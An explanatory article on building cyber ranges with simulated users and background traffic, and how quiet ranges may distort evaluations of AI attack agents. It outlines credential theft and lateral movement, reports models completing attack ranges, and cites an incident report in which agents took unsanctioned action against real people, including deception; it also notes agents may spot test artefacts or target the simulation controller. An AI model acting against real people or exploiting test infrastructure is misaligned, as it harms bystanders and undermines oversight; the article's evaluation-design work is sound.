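# Simulated users, background traffic and everyday activity in cyber ranges, and what a quiet network does to tests of AI attackers

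## What a cyber range contains and what a quiet one leaves out

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines built for security exercises, experiments or tests. People can attack it freely because nothing on it belongs to a working organisation. Training is probably the largest market for ranges, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk about the ranges of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). More recently, governments and AI companies have begun to run AI agents on ranges to find out how much of an attack the agents can carry out unaided. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a command line and chooses its next action based on what it observes.

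Most cyber ranges used to test AI attackers are quiet, meaning they contain machines, software and deliberate weaknesses but few signs that anyone works there. A busy range is the same kind of network with programs that simulate everyday activity by logging in, sending mail, opening files and logging out in the evening. The two would look identical on a network diagram, which is one reason the difference is easy to overlook.

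### An attack on a small office

A range might represent a firm of twelve people, with twelve workstations, a file server with shared folders, a mail server, and a directory service, which holds every account and determines who may log in where. The usual directory product is Microsoft's Active Directory. AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, which introduces the institute's open-source tool for building such tests, lists Active Directory services among the things its ranges simulate. The attacker's target would be the payroll folder, which only the finance staff and the administrator can open.

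The attack starts from a foothold, the first machine or account that the attacker controls, which here is a sales clerk's workstation. The attacker then carries out reconnaissance, which means finding out which machines, services, accounts and data exist. From the workstation, the attacker can see which other machines respond, which accounts the directory lists and which folders the clerk has permission to read. The clerk's inbox may also show that someone called Dana looks after the servers.

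Credential theft means obtaining passwords, password hashes (the scrambled form in which systems store passwords), or the tickets and tokens that prove a user has already logged in. An attacker can steal only credentials that are within reach. Suppose Dana logged in to the clerk's workstation that morning to fix a printer. Her usable credentials remain on the machine during that session and sometimes after it. The attacker can use them to take control of the file server, a step known as lateral movement, and open the payroll folder. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes much the same stages, but gives control of the whole domain (everything the directory manages) as the typical objective.

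Without Dana, the machines and software versions are the same, but no administrator has used the workstation to fix a printer, so it holds no administrator credentials. The inbox is also empty. The attack fails at credential theft, although the network is no better defended.

To keep the attack possible, a builder has to plant a substitute, such as a password left in a script or shared by two machines. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's published safety testing of its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists reused credentials, outdated software and configuration errors among the weaknesses built into a private range that the model solved.

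### Four layers of everyday life

What disappeared with Dana was a mixture of things that range builders can add separately.

Background traffic is network communication that belongs to neither the attack nor the defence. In the office, it consists of workstations fetching mail, looking up addresses, checking for updates and saving files to the server. A tool can generate all of this with nobody logged in. A network sensor would then record a normal working day, but the workstations would hold no more credentials than on a silent network.

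**Users acting on machines.** A simulated user is a program that acts as an employee on a range machine. It is sometimes called an NPC (a non-player character, as in video games), user emulation or a synthetic user persona. If it really logs in, it opens sessions like the one Dana's credentials were stolen from. It also produces traffic as a by-product, but generating traffic alone creates no sessions.

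**Content** is the layer of mail, documents, calendars and notes that people leave behind. A range can hold ten thousand plausible documents without having any users. Content matters to an attacker partly because it can link one part of a network to another. Ghanem gives the example of a suspicious-looking PDF in one part of a network that reveals the architecture of other parts. Ghanem says ranges assembled automatically from a stock of weaknesses tend to lack this coherence, because someone has to design the story as a whole.

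The state of a real network changes over time as people join and leave, passwords expire, files move and laptops go offline in the evening. If a range stays as it was built, whatever an attacker learns in the first hour is still true in the ninth, unless the attacker changes it. This is so even if the range contains a large store of documents.

The fidelity each layer needs depends on the test. Fidelity is how closely simulated activity matches real activity in the respects that matter for a given test. A trial of network sensors may need realistic traffic timing and volume but not readable emails. In a test of an agent that searches mailboxes for names and passwords, readable emails matter more than the timing and volume of traffic.

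A background asset is a machine or service that plays no part in the intended attack path. Adding background assets doesn't by itself add user activity. Forty idle servers added to the office would give the attacker more to search, and an experimenter could measure the extra effort by comparing networks that differ only in size. But nobody would log in to those servers or send messages from them.

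Active defenders do not make a range busy either. A defender is a person or program that watches for an attack and responds, for instance by cutting a machine off from the network. Defenders can work on a range with no simulated users, where their job is unusually simple because there is little harmless activity to set off false alerts. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, recommend that evaluators move beyond "passive vulnerable systems" to environments with active defenders, but an evaluator could fully follow that advice without adding any simulated users.

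### How evaluators test AI agents now

AISI began with capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must find a hidden string on a vulnerable server. They are easy to grade because a program only has to compare two strings. Ghanem objected that they leave out most of what makes an attack on an organisation difficult. The typical task is a handful of Linux containers on a flat network, where every machine can reach every other and a quick scan finds them all. It is very unlikely to include substantial red herrings or require long reconnaissance. Human players would find such work boring, Ghanem said, but it probably contains the bottlenecks that evaluators most need to measure.

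Ranges built for training people had some of the same faults. Many exist to demonstrate one vulnerability, so they limit the player's choice of actions and do little to obscure which ones are worth trying. AISI therefore built its own, running many virtual machines on powerful physical servers. This let it mix operating systems, put firewalls between parts of the network, install monitoring tools and check whether an attack had a real effect instead of whether the agent found a string. Ghanem also said that good ranges are scarce because the people who know how to build them are busy defending the real systems that the ranges would imitate.

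Questions after the talk brought out a limit of the ranges, which assumed that the attacker already had initial access. AISI made this assumption because there are many ways to get that access and it was more interested in what happens next. Ghanem then raised the separate possibility that users inside the network might be part of how an attacker extends that access. AISI was not evaluating this at the time of the talk.

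AISI's best-known range is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with four subnets and about 20 hosts. Its attack path has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment), but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

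A month later, a newer checkpoint of the same model solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these figures and describes the ranges as "small, undefended enterprise networks" where the attacker has already gained initial access.

By the summer, completing The Last Ones was no longer rare. In a joint assessment with AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) counted four publicly released closed models that had done it, and the two most reliable succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for release with downloadable weights, completed it in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. In AISI's own July comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to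 The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines cyber ranges as networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities arranged into sequential attack chains, without active defenders, defensive tooling or any penalty for setting off alerts. CAISI adds that one range, The Last Ones, contains an intentional attack path. These descriptions cover only the attack route and the defences. Neither mentions ordinary employees, though a real network of 20 hosts would normally have some.

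AISI also warned in the July post that the curves of steps completed cannot show whether an agent stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it cannot keep a long plan going. On a quiet range, the agent may also stall because it looks for something that a working office would supply but the range does not.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports the newest result, on a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off for the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which performed strongly on The Last Ones, never solved it. Zero Energy therefore addresses two standard complaints about earlier ranges, that they were weakly defended and that they contained a planted route.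 Neither change determines whether anyone appears to be working on the network, which is a separate design choice.

### Too easy, or too hard?

A quiet range may make an attacker look more capable than it would be on a real network. Nearly everything on the range was put there for the attack, so if the file server holds six documents, the agent has good reason to read all six. Ghanem described a real attack on a corporate network as open-ended exploration, in which a chain of vulnerabilities may lead nowhere and the attacker must avoid being caught throughout. A range without irrelevant mail, abandoned folders and the accounts of people who left years ago lacks most of the dead ends found on a real network.

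An AI agent would use part of its budget, the limit on tokens, tool calls or time in one run, on dead ends. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. An agent that used tokens on irrelevant mail would then probably complete fewer steps. How many fewer is unknown, since a capable agent might search ten thousand messages for a few words and use very few tokens on the rest.

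An attacker on a quiet, undefended range also does not need to hide, and a model can be good at attacking but much worse at hiding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that the model had an average success rate of 100% on network attack simulation and 52% on evasion. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 94% and 51%. The challenges were short and separate, so these results do not predict what either model would do in an office full of people, but they show how much an evaluator could miss by testing only the ability to attack.

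There is an equally good argument that a quiet range is harder to attack, because employees are a large part of what makes a real network vulnerable. They log in to machines they do not own, send each other passwords, and open attachments from people they think they know. A quiet range has nobody to deceive and no live credentials except those the builder planted. An agent that would have stolen Dana's credentials, or written to her in the clerk's name, has to find a technical flaw instead. Agents have attempted deception outside the range. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that in 10 of 122 range runs with open internet access, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive them.

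Planted credentials complicate both arguments. A password in a script is there at any hour, whereas Dana's session might last ten minutes, so the password can be easier to exploit than the session it replaces. It can also be harder to exploit, if the builder planted one route where a real office would have had a dozen by accident. On a network with neither employees nor planted credentials, the attacker can exploit only flaws in software and configuration, which takes more technical skill than an attack might on the same network on a working day.

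So a quiet range could overstate or understate a model's ability, and it could do both at different stages of one attack. The published scores are not enough to tell which. Adding users and traffic to Zero Energy couldn't raise the score of a model that already solves it in every completed run, or lower the score of one that never solves it. The score of 6 in 10 on The Last Ones could rise or fall, but with only ten attempts, a change of one or two solves could easily be luck.

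## Generating traffic without simulating the people behind it

Background traffic is the easiest of the four layers to add to a quiet range, because a program can produce it with nobody logged in. Network researchers have written such programs for decades, mostly to test routers and protocols. The programs copy different features of real traffic, and the features they leave out determine how well they can reproduce the traffic of an office under attack.

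### Replaying recorded packets

Replay starts from a packet capture, a file that holds a copy of every packet that passed some point in a real network, with the time it passed. A replay tool sends the same packets again at the same intervals. One such tool, tcpreplay, can also rewrite the addresses to suit the test network, as Sommers and Barford explain in *Self-Configuring Network Traffic Generation* (2004).

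Replayed traffic is as detailed as the capture, but shared captures have usually lost some detail. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), who surveyed 89 public datasets in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, note that owners of real traffic have to protect private information, for instance by changing the addresses or removing the payload (the contents of the packets), which makes the data less useful. Captures also go out of date as applications and protocols change.

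Replayed traffic cannot respond to anything, which is the larger problem for an attack test. Most office traffic uses TCP, a protocol in which two machines open a connection and then acknowledge the data they receive. For each connection, each machine picks a new starting number for counting bytes. If a builder replays a recorded visit to a file server against a live server, the live server answers the opening packet with a new number. The next recorded packet acknowledges the original server's number, so the live server rejects it and the connection fails. A builder can avoid this by sending both sides of the recording past a sensor, but then no machine on the range takes part in the conversation, and an attacker cannot influence it.

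If the recording includes a login, the account belongs to the organisation where the traffic was recorded and is also missing from the range's directory. An agent that found the account name in the traffic and tried to use it would waste part of its budget.

Recorded timings also reflect conditions on the original network. If a link was congested at 10:14 in the recording, the replayed packets arrive late at that point even when the new link is empty. *CellTwin* (2026) raises a similar objection to record-and-replay tools for mobile networks, where a trace shows only how the network reacted to one application's traffic at one moment.

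### Drawing traffic from measured distributions

Sommers and Barford's traffic generator, Harpoon, discards the packets and keeps statistics about them. It usually takes flow records as input, which many routers export. A flow is a series of packets between two address-and-port pairs using the same protocol. Its record gives the start and end times, packet count and byte count, but not the packets' contents.

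Harpoon extracts several distributions from these records: file sizes, gaps between connections, source addresses, destination addresses, and the number of active sessions in each interval of, say, five minutes. A Harpoon session is just a pair of addresses that exchange files for a while, so it does not involve a login.

Harpoon works out how many sessions an interval needs by simulating one session at a time. It draws a gap and a file size, adds the bytes to a running total, and repeats until the interval is over. If the total is below the measured volume, it adds another session. During the test, client programs request files of the drawn sizes from server programs over real TCP connections.

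A builder without measurements can generate traffic from formulas. Suppose the twelve-person office should have 30 network sessions an hour, each transferring one file. In a Poisson process, a new session is equally likely to start at any moment, however long ago the last one started. To produce this pattern, the generator draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and waits −2 ln *u* minutes before starting the next session. The mean gap is 2 minutes, and the median is not far below it, at 1.4 minutes.

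File sizes behave very differently. They are heavy-tailed, meaning that most are small but very large ones turn up far more often than a bell curve would allow. A common model is the Pareto distribution. With a minimum size of 10 kB and an exponent of 1.2, the probability that a file is larger than *x* kB is (10/*x*)^1.2, so the generator can compute each size as 10/*u*^(1/1.2). Six illustrative values of *u* give these files:

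| Random number *u* | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File size (kB) | 10.9 | 13.5 | 17.8 | 27.3 | 68.1 | 464 |

The first five files have a mean size of 27.5 kB and a median of 17.8 kB. Adding the sixth, which is larger than 99% of files, raises the mean to 100 kB but the median only to 22.6 kB. If the sixth file were a thousand times larger, the mean would rise further because it includes the size of every file, but the median would stay the same because it depends only on the files in the middle.

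In the long run, the median is 10 × 2^(1/1.2), or 17.8 kB, and the mean is 1.2 × 10/(1.2 − 1), or 60 kB. Only 12% of files are larger than the mean, and the largest 1% carry about 46% of all the bytes. As the exponent falls towards 1, the mean grows without limit while the median stays below 20 kB.

If the builder made every file 60 kB, the expected load would still be 1.8 MB an hour, but the network would never carry a file over 1 MB. The Pareto draws produce a file that large about once in an eight-hour day. Harpoon relies on earlier research which found that heavy-tailed file sizes, combined with sources that alternate between sending and idle periods, help explain why web traffic stays bursty even over long periods.

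The Poisson half of the example is less realistic. It works well for remote logins and file-transfer sessions that people start themselves, as long as the rate is steady within the hour. Many of the connections that follow don't fit it, because opening one web page can start several almost at once.

Sommers and Barford tested Harpoon with a week of flow records from the University of Wisconsin and two days of traffic from the University of Auckland. Harpoon closely matched the number of bytes and flows in each interval. But its packets averaged 1,106 bytes in one comparison, against 610 in the original Auckland traffic, and its timing did not match over fractions of a second.

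### Reproducing exchanges that react to the network

Tmix preserves the order of a conversation as well as the amount of data. It models a connection as a series of requests and replies, with the size of each and the pause before it. In one example from Adurthi and Weigle's *Realistic TCP Traffic Generation in ns-2 and GTNetS*, the machine that opened the connection sends 245 bytes. The other machine waits 51 milliseconds, returns 510 bytes, and closes the connection 6.3 seconds later. Tmix also records the shortest round-trip time and the packet loss rate so it can reproduce those conditions in the test.

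Tmix runs thousands of connections at once between testbed machines. In each connection, each side reads the other's data before it pauses and replies, according to GENI, a US project that ran shared networks for research. If an attacker copies enough data to fill a link, requests arrive late, so replies start late, as they would on a real network.

Swing, by Kashi Vishwanath and Amin Vahdat, also begins with a packet capture. It extracts distributions of user behaviour (such as the pause between requests), application behaviour (such as the sizes of requests and responses) and network conditions. It generates new traffic from these distributions, using ordinary TCP and UDP software on an emulated network. According to Vishwanath's page for the tool, *The Swing Traffic Generator*, experimenters can run the extraction and the generation separately. They can change a value in between, for instance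 shortening the round-trip times to make the traffic burstier.

Swing and Tmix both react to congestion, but not to anything an attacker might say or do to a person. The "user" in Swing is a set of probabilities for when the next request starts, and it has no inbox that an attacker could write to. Tmix works without identifying which application produced a connection. The 245 bytes might have been part of a login, but Tmix reproduces only their number and timing.

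### Neural models of flows and packets

Newer generators learn from captured traffic instead of using a hand-designed model. NetShare produces flow statistics, such as duration and packet count, or selected fields from packet headers. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. NetDiffusion turns captures into images, trains an image generator on them, and converts the generated images back into packets.

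*NetSSM* (Chu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) treats traffic more like text. It converts each byte of a capture into a token, adds labels for the application and markers between packets, and trains a model to predict the next token. The trained model then generates a new capture byte by byte. It uses the Mamba architecture, which keeps a running summary of what came before and can therefore handle long sequences.

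On the paper's measure of statistical distance, where zero means identical distributions, NetSSM averaged 0.05, NetDiffusion 0.06 and NetShare 0.18. Classifiers trained only on synthetic traffic reached 97% accuracy on real traffic when NetSSM generated the training data, but 16% with NetDiffusion and 13% with NetShare. So synthetic traffic can match the overall statistics of the original and still lack the patterns that distinguish one application from another.

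These scores cover social media, video calls and video streaming, not the traffic between an office workstation and its directory or file server. The generated traces are also short. NetDiffusion produces at most 1,024 packets, and NetSSM produces about ten times as many, roughly enough to copy a 15 MB file. *Packet-Level DDoS Data Augmentation Using Dual-Stream Temporal-Field Diffusion* (2025) found NetDiffusion's statistical similarity satisfactory only for TCP. For UDP, which carries most address lookups, the similarity was close to that of random data. *Packet-Level Traffic Modeling with Heavy-Tailed Payload and Inter-Arrival Distributions for Digital Twins* (2025) notes that diffusion models are also slow because they refine each sample in many steps.

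Even a perfect model of this kind would produce only a file of packets or a table of flows. A range builder would have to replay the packets to put them on the network, which would bring back most of the problems of replay. The packets may also lack contents. *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic* (2025) describes the output of both NetDiffusion and NetSSM as packet headers, which contain addresses and ports but not the text of an email.

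### Nothing behind the packets

An AI agent with a foothold works mostly on the machines themselves. On the sales clerk's workstation, it can see who is logged in, which programs are running, which documents someone opened recently and what is in the system log. Traffic replayed from a separate machine changes none of this. Even a perfect copy of the packets from Dana's login would leave no credentials on the workstation.

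If the generator runs on the workstation itself, the agent finds it. Harpoon appears as a running program with configuration files and a small web server that experimenters use to control it. An agent might reasonably take that web server for a target. In Harpoon's validation test, a single server machine also answered for a block of 256 addresses. An agent mapping such a network could find what appear to be hundreds of machines and spend part of its budget on a single computer.

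An agent that only listens to the network would notice less of this. But generated traffic can have regularities that real traffic lacks, as critics found in the traffic used for the 1998–99 DARPA evaluation of intrusion detectors.

### Does background traffic change the result?

Testing on quiet networks predates AI agents. For *Evaluating Distributed Systems* (2008), Vishwanath and Vahdat reviewed 35 papers from leading networking and systems conferences. They found that 11 of the 43 experiments in those papers had no background traffic, and that 29 of the papers tried only one model of it.

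In their own experiments, an application and background traffic competed for one shared link. They kept the application the same and changed the background, which was constant-rate traffic, traffic with Poisson arrivals, replayed captures, traffic generated by Swing, or no traffic at all. The applications were a web server, a video player and two tools that estimate a link's free capacity.

The web test downloaded 1 MB files while background traffic used about two-thirds of a 15 Mbps link. Constant-rate and Poisson traffic increased response time by about 200% when sent over UDP, which does not slow down for congestion, compared with 100% over TCP. Replaying a capture over UDP slowed the downloads more than Swing's version of the same traffic did, while replaying it over a single TCP connection slowed them less.

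Burstiness affected download times even when the average load was the same. On a 20 Mbps link with 13.2 Mbps of background traffic, the slowest tenth of downloads took at least 1,484 milliseconds with Swing traffic and 759 milliseconds with Poisson traffic. With 3.3 Mbps of background traffic, the two had similar effects.

The video player, which stored ten seconds of video in advance, was hardly affected unless the link had almost no spare capacity. But the capacity-estimating tools were so sensitive that their ranking could change. With 30 Mbps of background traffic on a 100 Mbps link, one tool was more accurate when the traffic was steady and the other when it was very bursty.

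The study measured delay and throughput without any attacks, so its percentages do not carry over to AI agents, though its finding that sensitivity depends on the application probably does. An agent that waits for each command to finish is more like the video player, and an extra second per download would rarely change what it does next. A scan with a short time limit is more sensitive to delay, because it may record a machine as absent when the reply is late. Neither effect bears on whether the agent finds a password.

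### When traffic alone is enough

Generated traffic is enough when the system under test processes only packets. For example, testing whether a network sensor can keep up with a fully loaded link does not require logged-in users at either end.

Sommers and Barford used Harpoon and a conventional generator, which spaces packets evenly, to send the same average load through a router. At about 600 Mbps, the router forwarded both streams equally well. At about 900 Mbps, it dropped packets from Harpoon but not from the conventional generator, so a test using only the conventional generator would have missed the problem.

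Faster links need special hardware. P4TG, a hardware traffic generator, could already produce constant-rate and Poisson traffic, which suits tests of sustained load. *High-Speed Generation of Periodic Traffic Patterns on P4TG* (2026) adds repeating patterns, including bursts that overload a server or switch but are so short that conventional monitoring barely detects them.

However, generated traffic may not be enough if a sensor test extends to investigating alerts. When a defender traces an alert to the workstation that supposedly sent the packets, the workstation's log should show a login and the program that opened the connection. With generated traffic, the log shows neither, or shows only the generator.

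## Scripted users on real machines

A program can operate a workstation as an employee would, opening the installed browser, mail client or word processor under the employee's account, so the network traffic comes from a real login and real applications. For example, the builder might script only a sales clerk opening a price list on the file server. The workstation then looks up the server's address, the directory service confirms the clerk's identity, the server sends the file, and the machines log these events under the clerk's name.

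In most such systems, a central controller stores a timeline for each simulated user, listing tasks with their times and delays. A client program on each workstation fetches its timeline and carries out the tasks.

### GHOSTS

GHOSTS is an open-source system from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU SEI), which runs exercises for US military teams that defend networks. Its designers wanted players to see no appreciable difference between human and program activity. According to *GHOSTS in the Machine* (Updyke, Dobson and colleagues, 2018), they judged each feature by whether it would look reasonable to someone standing behind the user's chair.

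This is why GHOSTS operates the machine's installed browser, although a few lines of code could request a web page directly. A direct request would leave no browser window or browsing history, and the designers expected players to notice such shortcuts. In the original version, simulated users could also run terminal commands, email one another, and save office documents locally or on a network drive. They could also stay idle until a set time or until a network event called for a response.

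GHOSTS separates the client program from the character it plays. The client can perform many actions but has no purpose of its own until it plays a character with a job, particular tasks and sometimes hostile intentions. Everything a character does appears under that character's own account. Because all clients communicate with the same server, a character could act on information that nobody in the story had passed on. GHOSTS therefore tracks what each character knows or could realistically know, and lets that knowledge grow during the exercise.

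The current release is GHOSTS 9. Its server side has the controller, a database, a management page, activity dashboards and a workflow automation tool, according to CMU SEI's *Quick Start*. None of this requires a language model, though researchers have since connected GHOSTS to one.

CMU SEI's *Managing Timelines* describes how a task reaches a workstation. An operator gives the controller a new timeline for one machine or a group. The controller holds it until the client on the machine next checks in. The client then carries it out and reports back. A full timeline replaces the client's standing instructions, while a partial one runs immediately alongside them. Partial timelines suit one-off events, such as an employee opening a suspicious file at 11:00. Each entry in a timeline names the type of application, the hours when it is active, the command, the delays before and after it, and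 whether to repeat it. CMU SEI's *What's New in GHOSTS v8* adds that clients can now keep a permanent connection to the controller, though the older check-ins still work.

Builders choose among three clients. The Windows client operates Microsoft Office, browsers and remote desktop connections, and CMU SEI recommends it where participants can watch the screen. The Universal client runs on Windows, Linux and macOS. The Lite client creates network and file activity without opening real applications, so one host can run 100 to 500 simulated users. An AI agent that took over a machine running Lite would still find many signs of everyday use missing, as it would on a machine with only generated traffic.

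Some tasks require a simulated user to log in to another machine. CMU SEI's *Secure File Transfer Protocol (sFTP) Configuration* describes a task that fetches files from another machine and places them in the Downloads folder. In another task, a simulated administrator can query a remote Windows machine for its users, files and running programs. This activity matters to an attacker because it leaves records of which accounts work on which machines.

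But GHOSTS does not necessarily log in the employee it simulates. In *GHOSTS v8.0 Implementation*, Bennouna (2025) set Windows to log in automatically at startup, then used scripts to start the client on many machines at once. A builder who does only this gets one long session on each workstation, without the logouts and new logins that real users produce.

In Cyber Forge, a two-week exercise described in the 2018 report, about 100 simulated users performed 1.65 million timeline operations in 34,579 user-hours, or about 48 an hour each. That is 346 hours per user, roughly two full weeks, so the clients apparently kept running at night, when most offices would be empty. After the first week, the researchers made the simulated users less active in response to feedback from players and observers. Players rated the realism highly, but only 22 of the 62 people who took part in three such exercises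 returned a survey, and the study had no comparison group without GHOSTS.

### LARIAT and Droids

An employee who finds the mail server down will try something else or take a break, but a simulated user that follows a list of timed tasks can't adapt in this way. LARIAT, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, is designed to give its virtual users some of that flexibility. Its developers first described it in 2002, and *Advanced Tools for Cyber Ranges* (Braje, 2016) describes a redesigned version.

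LARIAT separates the code that operates an application from the model that decides what to do with it. A modeller can combine web browsing and document writing to simulate an analyst who looks up facts and puts them into a report. When the model calls for a browser, LARIAT chooses one of those installed. LARIAT also detects failures, so a simulated user who cannot reach the company mail server can send the message by webmail instead.

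Each virtual user runs its own model, because a single server could not choose every action for tens of thousands of users. The server only distributes configurations, starts and stops the users, and checks for those that stop responding. Braje had also begun to model missions, in which several users each complete part of a larger job, such as producing the daily orders of an air operations centre.

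The laboratory built K0ALA for applications that offer no way for another program to control them. K0ALA works from the picture on the screen. To visit a website, it finds the address bar in the image, moves the mouse there, clicks and types. It can do this through a device connected to the machine's keyboard, video and mouse ports, in which case it needs no software on the workstation.

Because the applications are real, a virtual user can click a malicious link or open an infected file and give the attacker a working foothold. But each user needs a complete operating system, which limits how many fit on the same hardware. Lincoln Laboratory later licensed LARIAT to the company SimSpace for commercial use.

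Droids is a newer and lighter scheduler that researchers at the defence company Thales modelled partly on GHOSTS. Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) present it in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*. A builder assembles a scripted user from three kinds of job. A primitive job carries out one low-level action, such as requesting a page. A stochastic job adds randomness, and a composite job controls the order of other jobs or runs several at once. For the sales clerk, a composite job might run web browsing and file-server work at the same time. In the file-server work, stochastic jobs might select a file and the length of a pause, after which a primitive job copies the file.

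A profile sets how active each user is, how much of the activity uses the web or the file server, and how much the timing varies. The experiments had five ordinary users and two compromised machines, where simulated attackers ran the same kinds of job slowly. This is convenient for training detectors, because differences between normal and hostile activity do not come from using different software to generate them.

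Chance also makes AI agents harder to compare, because one run may happen to give the agent a useful login that another run lacks. A builder can reuse the same random numbers in every run, but the users' actions may still differ between runs once an agent slows a server or changes a file. Live adjustments can also make runs differ. *ACTING*, a platform for joining separate ranges (Christou, Michalopoulou and colleagues, 2026), lets trainers change the simulated users' timelines during an exercise. That suits teaching, but an evaluator would have to make the same changes in every run.

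### A user built from a transition table

A Markov chain is a simple way to vary what a simulated user does without making every action equally likely. The user is always in one of a few states, and the current state sets the probabilities for the next. The invented office worker below has four states, which are reading mail, editing a document, browsing the web and being away from the desk. An action is a message sent, a document saved or a page opened.

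| Current state | Next: mail | Next: document | Next: web | Next: away | Mean stay (minutes) | Actions per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 3 | 2 |
| Document | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 10 | 3 |
| Web | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.05 | 4 | 5 |
| Away | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The program draws the length of each visit using the same formula as for the gaps between network sessions in the twelve-person office, but with the mean stay from the table in place of 2 minutes. The median document visit is then 6.9 minutes, and occasionally a visit lasts half an hour or more. The program uses a second random number to choose the next state.

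In the long run, the share of visits that go to each state must equal the share arriving there from the other states. If *M*, *D*, *W* and *A* are the shares for mail, document, web and away, then

*M* = 0.70*D* + 0.55*W* + 0.80*A*

and the other columns give similar equations. Together with *M* + *D* + *W* + *A* = 1, they have the solution *M* = 0.4, *D* = 0.3, *W* = 0.2 and *A* = 0.1. For mail, the check is 0.70 × 0.3 + 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.4.

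These are shares of visits, not of time. The average visit lasts 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 6 minutes. Mail accounts for 1.2 of those 6 minutes, or 20% of the user's time. Documents take 50%, the web 13% and absence 17%.

At 6 minutes a visit, the user makes ten visits an hour: four to mail, three to documents, two to the web and one away from the desk. The expected number of actions is 4 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 27 an hour.

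A fixed schedule can reproduce all these averages by repeating an hour with four 3-minute mail visits, three 10-minute document visits, two 4-minute web visits and one 10-minute break. But the scheduled user then takes its break at the same minute every hour, so an attacker who watched it for a morning could predict its breaks for the rest of the week. The Markov user takes another break after a single task 14% of the time, and 11% of the time it completes at least 20 tasks before the next break, which is nearly two hours' work at the average pace.

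Giving all twelve employees the same schedule makes the problem worse. If they all start it together, the whole office is idle for ten minutes of every hour. With twelve independent Markov users, two are away on average, and the chance that all twelve are away at a given moment is about one in two billion.

This chain still imitates an employee poorly. It ignores the time of day, so the user is as likely to leave the desk at 9:10 as at 12:30 and never goes home. Separate tables for the morning, lunchtime and evening would fix most of that. Connecting the tasks to each other is harder. The user goes from mail to a document half the time, but not because the mail mentioned it. An agent that reads the user's inbox to find out which files matter would get no help from the user's behaviour.

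### Hung applications and missing breaks

Scripted users that run real applications are exposed to real faults. At Cyber Forge, Updyke and colleagues recorded 2,775 health problems in 205,598 checks, or about one problem for every 12 user-hours. A screenshot of LARIAT's control panel in Braje's article shows one group with 21 unresponsive users and 15 running normally. About halfway through a one-day exercise at the laboratory, successful website visits dropped sharply, perhaps because a web server was overloaded or someone had misconfigured a router. LARIAT could not yet respond to pop-up messages, and the article lists this ability as future work.

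Such faults can change the result of an attack test. If the program playing Dana hangs before the visit to fix the printer, no administrator credentials reach the sales clerk's workstation. If it hangs during the visit, Dana's session may stay open all night. The first fault would make the range harder to attack and the second would make it easier, even though the machines, weaknesses and planned timeline are the same. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a record of what the simulated users actually did, which may differ from the timeline.

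Isolation from the internet causes other faults. In one dataset from the Hürten experiments, browsers kept trying to send usage data to an outside service whose address they could not look up. The failed lookups made up about 216,000 of the 238,000 network flows and badly disrupted the trained detector. Browsers on a real network also send usage data, but the lookup usually succeeds, so they don't keep repeating it.

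Some unrealistic behaviour comes from settings that nobody changed. The sample timeline in CMU SEI's *Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI) Configuration* runs from midnight to midnight, with a 20-second wait after each round of queries and random variation switched off. A builder can vary the wait by up to 50% either way, which would hide the 20-second rhythm, but the simulated administrator would still query machines through the night.

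### What the user program leaves behind

An agent on the workstation can find the client program, as it can the traffic generator Harpoon. In the GHOSTS 9 documentation, Windows users start the client by running ghosts.exe, and a configuration file next to it contains the controller's address. Ludus, a tool for building ranges, puts the client in a folder named ghosts_client, according to Ludus' *GHOSTS client*. A builder can rename files and folders, but the running program and its connections are harder to disguise.

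The messages used to control simulated users can outnumber the users' actions. At Cyber Forge, clients exchanged 3.7 million polling messages with the server, more than two for every action by a simulated user. The designers wanted to hide this traffic from players. A separate management network can keep it off the exercise network, but an agent that controls a workstation may still find the workstation's second network connection.

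An agent that recognises the program learns that the clerk is not a person, and may stop trying to deceive the clerk or start treating the whole network as a test. It may also take an interest in the GHOSTS controller, since anyone who took it over could run terminal commands on every simulated employee's machine. The standard installation comes with published default passwords for the dashboards and the database, which a careful builder would change.

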